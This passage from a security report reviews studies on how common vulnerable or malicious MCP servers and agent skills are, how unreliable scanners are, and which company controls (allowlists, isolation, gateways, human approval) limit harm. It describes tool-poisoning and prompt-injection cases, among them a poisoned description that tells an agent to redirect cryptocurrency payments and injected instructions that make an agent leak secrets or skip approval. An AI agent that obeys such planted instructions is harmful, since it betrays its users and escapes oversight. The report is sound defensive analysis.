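Some studies, such as *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), count any known type of coding mistake. Others check whether an attacker could exploit the mistake. *Hunt Them All*, written by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company TrendAI, applies this stricter test to open-source MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses a scanner to search the official MCP registry for eight types of weakness and measures how often the scanner is wrong.

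Two studies looked specifically for tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a scanner, while *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (Lusk, 2026) checked every suspected case by hand.

The January 2026 study by Liu and colleagues searched skills in two marketplaces for vulnerabilities, using a broad definition. In March, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested whether skills flagged by scanners still looked suspicious when considered with the rest of their project. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, released ClawHub's own verdicts on its skills.

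| Study | Sample | What counted as a problem | Check on the results | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 MCP servers, March 2025 | Ordinary code vulnerabilities; tool poisoning | Automated scanners | 7.2%; 5.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Malicious code, careless code or risky patterns | Two researchers labelled 200 skills | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its repository, March 2026 | A suspicious repository | AI review, with 18 repositories checked by hand | 0.52% |
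| Lusk | 1,139 MCP servers, March 2026 | Tool poisoning | Hand check of all seven alerts | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 MCP repositories in Python | Any catalogued coding weakness | Code analysis with some AI review | 86.0% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills, May 2026 | A "malicious" verdict from ClawHub | Automated AI review | 0.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | MCPZoo's servers, July 2026 | Any risk that scanners reported | Hand check of a sample of alerts | 96.89%, but under half the sampled alerts were true |
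| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | A high-severity weakness | One person labelled 294 alerts and 120 files without alerts | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 MCP repositories | A flaw an attacker could exploit | Hand check of 438 alerts | About 4% of sampled alerts |

Whether a study counts missing authentication as a vulnerability can by itself greatly change the result. Oliveira and Fiser do not count it, because most MCP servers lack authentication. In Kraishan's study, most of the high-severity findings are code that exposes a server to a network without proper protection. Lusk found that 53% of servers had no authentication.

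Liu and colleagues' 26.1% is one of the better-checked figures. Two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing the detector's results. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% had a real problem by the study's definition, and it found 82.5% of all the skills that did. These errors nearly cancel out:

26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 = 27.4%

The researchers' own range is 23% to 30%. The broad definition is a bigger problem, because it includes skills that merely fail to fix the version of a package they use. A narrower group, 5.2% of skills, had patterns that the researchers think strongly suggest malice. But they set each pattern's severity in advance, so a skill that downloads and runs a script from the web falls into this group even if the script is a legitimate installer.

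Careful checking ruled out most of the reported vulnerabilities that Oliveira and Fiser sampled. An AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of them at random and had another AI model review them. That model kept 438, and people confirmed 93 of those. In most of the rejected alerts, the agent had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it reported that an attacker could change a database through a server that already let its users do so.

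Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are vulnerable. They multiplied the number of repositories by the 4.1% confirmation rate, but that rate is the share of alerts that were confirmed. Applying it to 15,000 alerts gives about 610 vulnerabilities, in fewer than 610 repositories because some have more than one. The true number could also be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that the second model rejected.

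### What MCPZoo found about scanners

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the scanners behind such figures were reliable. Earlier tests had covered few running servers. The first release of their collection, described in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had just over 10,000 working servers. The July 2026 version had about 37,000, which let the researchers test scanners on a large part of the ecosystem.

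Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave inconsistent results. Even if every alert had been correct, warnings on 97% of servers would hardly help a company choose between them.

It doesn't follow that half the servers are safe, because one server can have several alerts. Suppose a server has four, and each has a 40% chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is true is:

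1 − 0.6^4 = 0.87, or 87%

Alerts are probably not independent, since one badly written rule can misfire several times on the same server. The MCPZoo result is therefore good evidence that individual alerts are unreliable, but it doesn't show what share of servers are risky. Even a correct alert may describe only a minor flaw.

In Kraishan's hand-labelled sample, 56% of scanner alerts were correct, but the rate varied greatly by type. Scanners were right in 39 of 42 alerts about packages without a fixed version, but in only 7 of 42 about command injection, in which an outsider's text runs as a command. Pattern matching can easily detect a missing version number, but confirming command injection requires tracing whether outside text ever reaches the command. Correcting for false alerts lowered the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

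### Why marketplaces flag such different shares

Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These rates aren't directly comparable because each marketplace used different scanners. ClawHub used VirusTotal and an AI-based detector, skills.sh used several outside products, and SkillsDirectory used more than 50 fixed rules.

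The researchers also ran the same two scanners on skills from both ClawHub and skills.sh, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace's own scanners | 46.8% | 23% |
| The researchers' AI-based analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The marketplaces differ much less when the same scanner is used on all of them. Some of the remaining difference may come from the skills themselves. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills included a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, and scripts give scanners more to flag.

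Using more scanners also raises the total if one alert is enough to flag a skill. The three scanners on skills.sh flagged 13.8%, 7.7% and 3.8% of the skills they examined, but 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one. When one flagged skill was enough to flag a whole repository, 45.9% of the repositories on skills.sh counted as malicious, and the share was even higher among popular ones.

### What a skill's source repository adds

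A scanner usually examines a skill by itself. A skill that reads passwords and contacts an outside server may look like theft, but this behaviour makes sense if the skill is part of a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore compared flagged skills with the GitHub repositories they came from.

One study randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository from skills that both Cisco's scanner and the study's own AI-based analysis rated high-risk. The repository could be downloaded for 2,887 pairs. For these, an AI model compared the skill with the project's documentation and some of its code. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still involved a suspicious repository.

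This is strong evidence that scanners flag too much when they lack context, but it doesn't mean that 0.52% of all skills are malicious. The sample contained only flagged skills and left out ClawHub, which hosts skills itself and so offers no GitHub project to compare. The largest known malware campaign also took place on ClawHub. The 15 pairs include only skills that matched their project and whose project looked suspicious. In another 121 pairs, the skill had a weak connection to its repository or the repository had little history, and an attacker's skill might well be among them.

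An attacker could also fool the check by writing a convincing project and putting the harmful code in a part the AI model didn't read. The model read at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's main documentation, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Two researchers examined 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small could miss a fairly common problem. If 15% of the repositories were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 18.

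### What disagreement between scanners means

Scanners rarely find the same problems, so a company can't assume that a second scanner's alert confirms the first. Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' reports on 386 marketplace skills in November 2026. Scanners use different names for similar risks, so the researchers first translated the reports into a common list of attack methods, such as running harmful code or tampering with the packages a skill installs.

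The researchers then counted each combination of a skill and a reported mechanism once. Of 773 combinations, 618 (79.9%) appeared in only one scanner's reports. When they repeated the comparison with three scanners on 317 skills from a collection of known malicious ones, the share was 82.4%, so scanners also disagree about malicious skills.

These percentages could mean that each scanner finds real problems the others do not look for, or that some scanners raise false alarms or miss real threats. Gao and colleagues compared the reports with one another, not with a verified list of what each skill does, so the percentages cannot show which explanation is right.

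Some of the disagreement is only about classification. In one malicious skill, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloaded and ran a program. The researchers' list places Cisco's finding under package tampering and the other scanner's under code execution, so this shared finding adds two combinations to the single-scanner total.

Another skill, for sending voice messages, passed an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this high-severity and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector approved the skill with a warning about something else, and the other two scanners approved it without flagging the token. Snyk may have caught a danger that the other three missed, or it may have been too strict about a common practice.

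Koc and colleagues provide some evidence that scanners differ in what they cover. They compared three scanners on ClawHub's skills at the end of May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills.

Part of this gap is unavoidable because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.8%, and a third scanner, which looks for risky patterns in code and text, 6.6%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two did, most of its alerts would have had no match. But even with these rates taken into account, the scanners agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

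The scanners also examine different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector analyses a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. The difference fits their purposes, but it could also arise because an AI model made ClawHub's final decisions after seeing the scanners' results and may have trusted VirusTotal more. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, which makes SkillSpector. They decline to estimate how many skills are malicious.

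*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite concern that deserved human review, a much lower bar than malice.

| Scanner | Alerts that people agreed with | Concerns the scanner found |
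|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Code and text patterns | 74.8% | 21.7% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% |

All three scanners raised false alarms and missed real concerns. Human reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that none of the scanners had flagged. The scanners' disagreement on ClawHub therefore reflects errors as well as differences in coverage, and a skill that passes all three may still need review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, and may not hold for the whole marketplace. The test was also somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, which is designed to find malware, not every concern a reviewer might have.

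### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a scanner that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 tools and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- Correct alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.10 = 990
- Share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,080 = 8.3%

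Counting every alert as a malicious tool would put the malicious share at 10.8%, nearly eleven times the true figure. The scanner would also miss 10 malicious tools.

The same scanner looks much better when the problem is common.

| Tools with the problem | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 997 | 3% |

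A scanner that reliably detects common coding weaknesses may be nearly useless for estimating how many tools are malicious. If 1% of tools are malicious, false alarms outnumber correct alerts once the scanner wrongly flags more than about 0.9% of the other tools.

Some real scanners perform far worse than the one in the example. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner detected 15.9% of the attacks that used tampered MCP servers and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%. At those rates, it would produce about 16 correct alerts and 1,614 false ones in a marketplace with 100 malicious tools among 10,000. About 1% of the alerts would be correct, which is what a company would get by flagging tools at random.

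That test used the scanner's offline mode, which applies fixed rules to a server's list of tools. The offline mode could not detect attacks that changed only the server's code, and it missed reworded instructions. The paper also presents a competing detector, so its authors had a reason to choose a test on which existing products do badly.

### Is tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers or almost none?

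Hasan and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of MCP servers show tool poisoning, and Liu and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that skills may carry similar risks. The abstract of Hasan and colleagues' paper gives the figure alongside a total of 1,899 servers. According to the method section, however, the researchers ran the poisoning scanner on only a random sample of 83 repositories because each server took so much work to set up.

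In a sample of that size, 5.5% is only four or five repositories. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The method section also describes the scanner's results as potential instances, so some could be false alarms.

Lusk's scan flagged seven of 1,139 servers, and a hand check confirmed none of them. Two were security tools that contained typical attack phrases because they search for those phrases. Another was a deliberate test case, one used similar wording to protect its own model, and one had an ordinary description of an input. Lusk's post explains only these five, although it states that the check covered all seven.

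Kraishan also found no tool poisoning in the official registry and calculated that the true rate is at most 0.027%. This limit is too low because it is based on all 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. The same formula with that number gives a limit of about 0.09%.

These results suggest that the share of public MCP servers containing obvious tool poisoning is probably well below 1%, not 5.5%. Both scans searched public code for known patterns, so they could have missed disguised instructions and could not cover remote servers whose code is private. A scan of public code also cannot detect attacks on users, so it does not justify Lusk's conclusion that nobody is exploiting the weakness.

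### Vulnerability, malice and harm

The evidence is strongest for vulnerabilities. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 documented vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from a US government database and from GitHub. This count is a minimum because it includes only flaws that someone had found and reported. Kraishan's corrected figure of about 7.6% is a reasonable estimate of how common serious weaknesses are in the official registry. Most of those weaknesses involve network exposure, which matters less if a server runs only behind a company's firewall.

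Malicious tools appear to be much rarer most of the time, but their share can change quickly. Koi judged 12% of ClawHub's skills malicious during the campaign of early 2026, while ClawHub judged 0.3% malicious at the end of May. The two counts used different methods, and ClawHub had removed many malicious skills in between. ClawHub also labels some tools malicious because they break its rules, even if they don't harm the person who installs them, such as a skill that promotes ways around websites' bot checks.

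Any count of tools still online leaves out those that a marketplace or author has already deleted. Liu and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, because the repositories were gone. If malicious skills were more common among them, the study understates the share of skills that are malicious.

Counts also go out of date quickly. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was a takeover. Among servers that changed at all, the first change typically came on the day of publication.

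Much less is known about how much harm these tools cause. A malicious tool harms a company only when someone installs it, and a vulnerable one only when an attacker exploits it. The share of tools with a problem is also a poor guide to how many users face it, because downloads are concentrated in a small share of tools. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub had 46.9% of the downloads.

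These counts would miss some of the worst known losses. The Drift thefts relied on stolen tokens, so a scan of Drift's code for malicious behaviour would have found nothing.

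## Controls that companies place on third-party tools

A company can control a third-party tool at every stage from request to removal. Suppose a customer support employee asks for an MCP server that lets the agent look up late parcels. An independent developer wrote the server, which runs on the employee's computer and queries a delivery firm's website. The agent already has access to the company's online ticketing service.

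Much of the official advice for such a case comes from two documents. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, and five partner agencies released guidance on agents on 1 May, and the NSA published a paper on MCP the same month. Both documents offer the judgement of experienced agencies, but neither reports tests of the controls it recommends.

### Finding the tools already in use

Before approving a new tool, a company needs to know what its agents already use. The NSA advises keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security problems. When a researcher discloses a flaw, the security team can look up which computers have the affected version.

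An inventory built from requests leaves out tools that employees installed without asking. The NSA therefore also recommends scanning the company's network regularly for MCP servers that lack a login, have known flaws or never received approval. Servers can change the network port they use, so companies should compare each scan with the previous one.

Network scans miss many local servers because these servers exchange messages with the host application inside the computer and open no port. Finding them requires software on the computer itself. Okta, which sells login services to companies, says it offers a separate subscription that looks for unregistered agents through browsers, devices and network traffic (Okta, 2026).

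An inventory blocks nothing, but the later controls work only on tools the company knows about.

### Allowlists and private marketplaces

An allowlist is a list of the tools a company has approved, and the company blocks all others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as tools, and checking regularly that they are still secure. A company can offer the approved tools through an internal catalogue, called a private marketplace. The NSA suggests using the MCP project's registry service for this and running servers locally where possible.

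An allowlist works even if nobody can recognise the malware. If a company's agents could install only approved skills, they could not have loaded the ClawHavoc skills from ClawHub. An allowlist would also stop an agent from installing a retired server whose name appeared in its training data. But it would not stop an employee who found a ClawHavoc skill's web page and pasted its false setup command into a terminal. Preventing that also requires limits on what employees can run.

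A company's list of approved tools has to identify each tool precisely. The NSA warns that some agent software chooses unpredictably between tools with similar names, so an attacker may be able to substitute a tool with the same name as an approved one. Recording each tool's source and exact version reduces this risk. The list also has to stay current, since an outdated one can leave agents with more access than the company intended.

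### Review and version pinning

A reviewer of the parcel server would read its code, its tool descriptions and the notes on each input, and check where the server sends data. The NSA advises companies to choose maintained projects and apply their strictest code review to MCP servers. Scanners can help but are too unreliable to replace a human reviewer.

The six agencies also recommend standard tool descriptions without persuasive language. If the company's software replaced the developer's description with one the company wrote, it would remove any hidden instructions and the invented endorsements that can make an agent favour a malicious skill.

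The company then pins the reviewed version. Pinning is not enough for skills, according to Badhe and colleagues. A digital signature confirms who published a skill, and a hash confirms that nobody has changed it, but neither shows whether its written instructions are harmful. Their test framework, SkillSec-Eval, therefore adds an AI model that checks whether a skill's description, permissions and instructions are consistent.

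The framework also compares each update with the previous version, checking for new permissions, changed instructions, substituted tools and new dependencies. A company could use the same comparison to save review time, giving a spelling correction a quick check and a request for file access a full review. But new permissions can't be the only trigger for a full review. The harmful update to postmark-mcp added one line of code and needed no new permission, because the server could already send email.

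A tool pinned to one version can still change through remote code, linked content or a flaw like Plugin4Shell. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone has to review each new version promptly.

### Isolating the tool

Review can miss harmful tools, so the next control limits what a tool can do. The NSA advises treating any tool that an agent runs as potentially high-risk. It recommends using the operating system's security features to block each tool from files and networks it does not need.

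Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, built and tested a system of this kind for MCP servers. It borrows the idea of app permissions from Android phones and works in three steps:

1. Each server has a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. A server starts with no access at all.
2. When the server runs, the user approves specific permissions within those kinds, such as one folder or one web address.
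3. AgentBound starts the server in a container that has only the approved folders, settings and addresses. The server's own code does not change.

The parcel server would get access to the delivery firm's address and to none of the employee's files.

In the simplest test, the researchers wrote a server designed to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without AgentBound. When they blocked only its network access, the server read the key but could not send it. When they also blocked access to the key file, the server could not read the key.

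In a test of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped attacks from nine, although one of the nine combined several attacks and AgentBound stopped only some of them. It missed the other five. One of these had a poisoned description with instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool. AgentBound did not block this attack because the server itself never accessed a forbidden file or address.

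The postmark-mcp theft would probably have succeeded for a similar reason. An email server must be able to contact the email service, and the hidden recipient was part of an ordinary request to that service.

Fourteen servers are too few to estimate how often AgentBound would protect a company. The researchers also wrote the manifests for ten of them by hand during testing, and a tester approved the permissions. A busy employee who approved access to a whole disk instead of one folder would get much less protection.

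### What isolation costs

In these tests, AgentBound's isolation added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and, on average, less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation. Those times exclude downloading and installing the server.

Writing the manifests takes more effort, so Bühler and colleagues built an AI system to generate them from a server's code and documentation. They report 80.9% accuracy, as judged by the servers' own developers. But 74% of the 96 projects they contacted did not reply. The published percentages correspond to 17 accepted manifests and four rejected ones, so the accuracy figure appears to be based on only 21 judgments.

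The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 possible permissions (96.4%). This figure overstates the accuracy of the generated manifests, because most servers need only a few of the 17 permissions and many of the others are easy to rule out, such as microphone access for a parcel tracker. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers (58%). Errors in a manifest can break a function that lacks a permission it needs, or leave the tool with too much access.

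AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the network restrictions, so a malicious installation script could contact any address, though only from inside the container. If the server is remote, the company cannot put the operator's computer in a container and can control only what its agents send to it.

### A separate identity for each agent

The parcel server needs no access to customer accounts, but the agent that uses it also reads and updates support tickets. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Company systems can then refuse any agent or key not in the register.

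They also recommend narrow credentials that expire when the job is done, and a new permission check for every request. In their example of the compromised scheduling component, such a check would have given the company a chance to stop the attacker.

For the ticketing service, the agent might receive a token that lasts an hour and lets it read and comment on tickets but not export the customer list. Someone who stole the token could do less with it and would have less time to use it. In the Drift case, each stolen token would have worked only briefly if the tokens had been short-lived, but an attacker who stayed inside Drift's systems could have kept stealing new ones.

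Giving an agent a separate identity does not protect the company from prompt injection. If an injected instruction causes the agent to request something its token allows, the request is valid.

### Central approval through Cross App Access

Employees usually approve an agent's connections to online services themselves, as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai. Cross App Access moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work applications.

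Okta initially led the design of this open protocol, which extends OAuth. MCP has adopted it as an official extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, and the Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable in June 2026. An administrator first defines which application may connect to which service. Okta calls this a "managed connection", and it works in only one direction. According to IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), the draft standard behind the protocol, a connection then works as follows:

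1. The employee logs in to the agent application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for permission to reach a particular service on the employee's behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy. It can refuse, or approve less access than the application requested.
4. If it approves, it issues a signed grant. In the draft's example, this grant lasts 300 seconds.
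5. The application presents the grant to the service's authorization server, which can still narrow or refuse the access. If it accepts, it issues an access token.
6. The application uses that token to call the service.

Employees do not see a separate consent page for each service. The company can set policy in one place and has a record of its access decisions, and employees are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

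Central approval can also make a dangerous combination of tools more likely, because the agent application connects to every approved service at first login, including services that the day's task does not require. Administrators can reduce this risk by approving services for particular groups of employees instead of the whole company.

Cross App Access also does not stop employees from approving outside applications themselves, so a company has to restrict those approvals separately. If Vercel had used Cross App Access but still let employees connect any outside application to their Google accounts, the employee's "Allow All" grant would still have gone through.

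### What administrators can control in current agents

Anthropic has built the extension into Claude. Administrators can authorise MCP servers for their users across Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and the identity provider can vary access by an employee's group and role. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, also supports the extension.

Okta was the first identity provider to support it. In June 2026 Okta (2026) announced a beta programme with Anthropic whose customers included Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, reports that the Claude feature has since become generally available and added support for Datadog, Notion and Slack. On 24 August Okta included Cross App Access in its core login product at no extra charge.

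The third-party service also has to support the extension. The first services to do so included Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. The extension may not be available to every customer of these services, since Atlassian describes its support as a private beta. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* notes that extensions are never active by default, so administrators have to set this one up.

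These controls cover connections to online services, but they do not inspect a skill's instructions or limit which files a local server can open. A local server with a fixed access key in its settings can also bypass the identity provider. The parcel server still needs review and isolation, even if the company manages the agent's ticketing access centrally.

### Gateways that check each call

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and their tools, records tool calls, and can block them. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, and sending the logs to the company's existing security monitoring. It also recommends an outgoing proxy, which lets the tools reach only approved addresses, or data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information leaving the company.

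The six agencies advise keeping agents from changing their own logs. They also want a person to review any request to delete audit records. This would make it harder for an attacker who controls an agent to hide what it did.

A gateway can also decide whether an agent has the authority to make a particular call. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives an example in which a user has permission to read a calendar note, but a tool's description tells the agent to forward a secret to an attacker. Permission to read the note does not include permission to send the secret, so the system should block the call even if the model follows the description.

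The researchers tested such checks on simulated office tasks with live models, and on unmodified third-party MCP servers in an isolated network. They found three limits:

- A model may never attempt the attack in a given test. A harmless result may then be due to the model and not the control.
- Strict permissions can block legitimate variations of a task.
- A check on the destination does not detect sensitive content in an ordinary input to an approved service.

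The last limit matters for the parcel server because, even if the gateway allows only calls to the delivery firm, an injected instruction could make the agent put a customer's private details in the parcel number field. A rule that accepts only valid parcel numbers would block most such attempts. Writing a rule is much harder for a tool that sends free text, such as an email.

Filters that look for confidential data may help with free text, but Badhe and colleagues list summarising and paraphrasing as ways data can get past systems that track it. The NSA considers MCP gateways immature and urges caution when they handle sensitive data. A gateway that records complete inputs collects confidential information from many tools in one place, so the company has to protect the gateway as carefully as the systems behind it.

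### Human approval of important actions

Some actions are too risky to leave to automatic checks. The six agencies recommend human approval for actions such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could be persuaded to skip it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

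Approval works only if the person can see what they are approving. The Cursor dialog in Invariant Labs' demonstration did not make this possible. A useful approval prompt would show the complete inputs and where they will be sent.

It also has to be rare enough for people to read it. Suppose the support agent handles 100 tickets a day and makes four calls for each. If every call needs approval and each decision takes 10 seconds, an employee spends more than an hour a day on 400 prompts:

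400 × 10 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

An employee who has approved a few hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. If only refunds and messages to new outside addresses need approval, the employee might get five requests a day and could examine each one properly. The company would then rely on isolation, narrow credentials and the gateway to secure the remaining calls.

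AgentBound can increase the number of consent prompts, because a permission that changes with each task, such as access to a different folder, needs new consent every time. Permissions that never change can go in the manifest.

### Removing the tool

If the company no longer needs the parcel server or finds a problem with it, the security team can take it off the allowlist, but this only prevents new installations. Existing copies keep working until someone deletes them, as they did with postmark-mcp. The inventory should help the team find those copies. The team must also revoke any credentials the server held.

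Access to online services can continue for a while after an administrator withdraws it. The MCP documentation describes central revocation as "taking effect immediately" across all client applications. Okta, however, says that an administrator using its product has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server to stop an agent from getting new tokens. Tokens the agent already has keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them separately.

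The two accounts are consistent if "immediately" applies to new permissions. If tokens last an hour, a thief could still have access for up to an hour. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* also notes that each application manages the tokens it issues, so logging a user out of Okta may not cancel all of that user's tokens.

Okta's "kill switch" is also manual. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger it automatically, so Okta advises companies that need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and write down the shutdown steps in advance.

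### Which controls have experimental evidence

| Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Inventory and network scans | Judgement of government agencies |
| Allowlist | Judgement, supported by known attacks that it would have blocked |
| Version pinning | The hash reliably identifies reviewed code, but four agents failed to check it |
| Isolation | Tests of AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers |
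| Separate agent identities | Judgement, and a weak survey association with fewer incidents |
| Cross App Access | A public specification and suppliers' descriptions |
| Permission checks on each call | Tests with live models and real MCP servers |
| Human approval | Judgement, with a demonstration that a poorly designed prompt can fail |

Some controls can be justified without experimental evidence. For example, an agent that cannot load a malicious skill cannot follow its instructions. Experiments matter more for controls that depend on people reading prompts or software interpreting text, because these can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

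*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compares 12 published defences with a list of 23 types of attack. No single defence covers more than 34% of the list. The paper's proposed combination covers 91%, but this figure is theoretical, based on the design and not on tests. The percentages also weight every type of attack equally, so they do not measure how many real attacks a company would stop. They do support the agencies' advice to use several overlapping controls.

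Companies can check for gaps in their controls using the lists of common software risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. Acharya and Gupta consider two entries on its list for LLM applications directly relevant to MCP: excessive agency (giving an AI system too much power) and supply-chain risk. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for planning defences but warn that the LLM list may not fully cover attacks specific to agents. They also refer readers to OWASP's newer list for agentic applications.

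### Delay, lost functions and unofficial use

The parcel server may save the support team time every day, but only once its review is finished. Isolation can also break a tool when an update needs a permission the company has not yet approved. If agents use only pinned versions, even a routine update has to wait for a reviewer.

The six agencies' official advice is to put resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency gains, and to start with low-risk tasks before gradually allowing more. A company that follows this advice would keep agents away from sensitive work, including some of the work where they might be most valuable.

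Strict controls can also lead employees to avoid the approved process. Someone who has waited weeks for the parcel server might install it on a personal computer, where the company has no isolation or logs, and paste in customer data. According to the MCP project, having to approve each server separately slows adoption and pushes people towards "brittle workarounds". The project bases this on community feedback, gives no figures, and made the claim while announcing its own solution.

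Some controls can make tools easier to use. Cross App Access shows employees fewer consent pages, and a private marketplace with tools ready to install gives them less reason to look elsewhere. A company can also match the amount of review to the risk, by quickly approving a parcel tracker with no file access and spending more time on a tool that can read the whole mailbox.

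## What companies did after specific incidents

After a security incident, a company can keep an agent as it is, give it up, add controls, reduce the agent's access or switch to another product. A simple calculation shows why the last three options are often better than giving the agent up.

### A rule for deciding whether to deploy

A company gains from an agent if the benefit exceeds the expected loss plus the cost of controls. The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so the net gain is:

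benefit − (chance of loss × size of loss) − cost of controls

Take an invented company whose agent brings in $500,000 a year. A serious incident would cost it $5 million, and its controls cost $100,000 a year. If the chance of an incident is 2% a year, the net gain is:

$500,000 − (0.02 × $5,000,000) − $100,000 = $300,000

Suppose news of an attack on a similar agent convinces the company that the chance is really 8%. The expected loss rises to $400,000 and the net gain falls to zero. But if controls costing $200,000 would cut the chance to 3%, the company would still gain $150,000. The table adds two more options with invented numbers.

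| Situation | Benefit | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Controls | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $500,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| After the news, no change | $500,000 | 8% | $5 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Stronger controls | $500,000 | 3% | $5 million | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| No access to customer records | $300,000 | 8% | $1 million | $100,000 | $120,000 |
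| A different agent | $450,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The stronger controls would not have been worth buying before the news. If they cut the chance of loss by the same proportion, from 2% to 0.75%, they would have cost an extra $100,000 and reduced expected losses by only $62,500 a year. At the higher estimate of risk, they reduce expected losses by $250,000 a year. An incident can therefore lead a company to buy controls that it previously had good reason not to buy.

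In practice, the chance of loss is very uncertain, and published counts of vulnerable tools don't measure it. A temporary ban can make sense while a company learns more. In the example, a three-month ban would cost a quarter of the yearly gain, or $75,000 at the original estimate. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss should be more cautious than this rule implies, because the rule is based only on the average outcome.

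### The first restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose skill marketplace attackers filled with malware in early 2026. Three large South Korean technology companies restricted it within weeks of it becoming popular: Naver (a search engine), Kakao (a messaging app) and Danggeun (a marketplace for second-hand goods).

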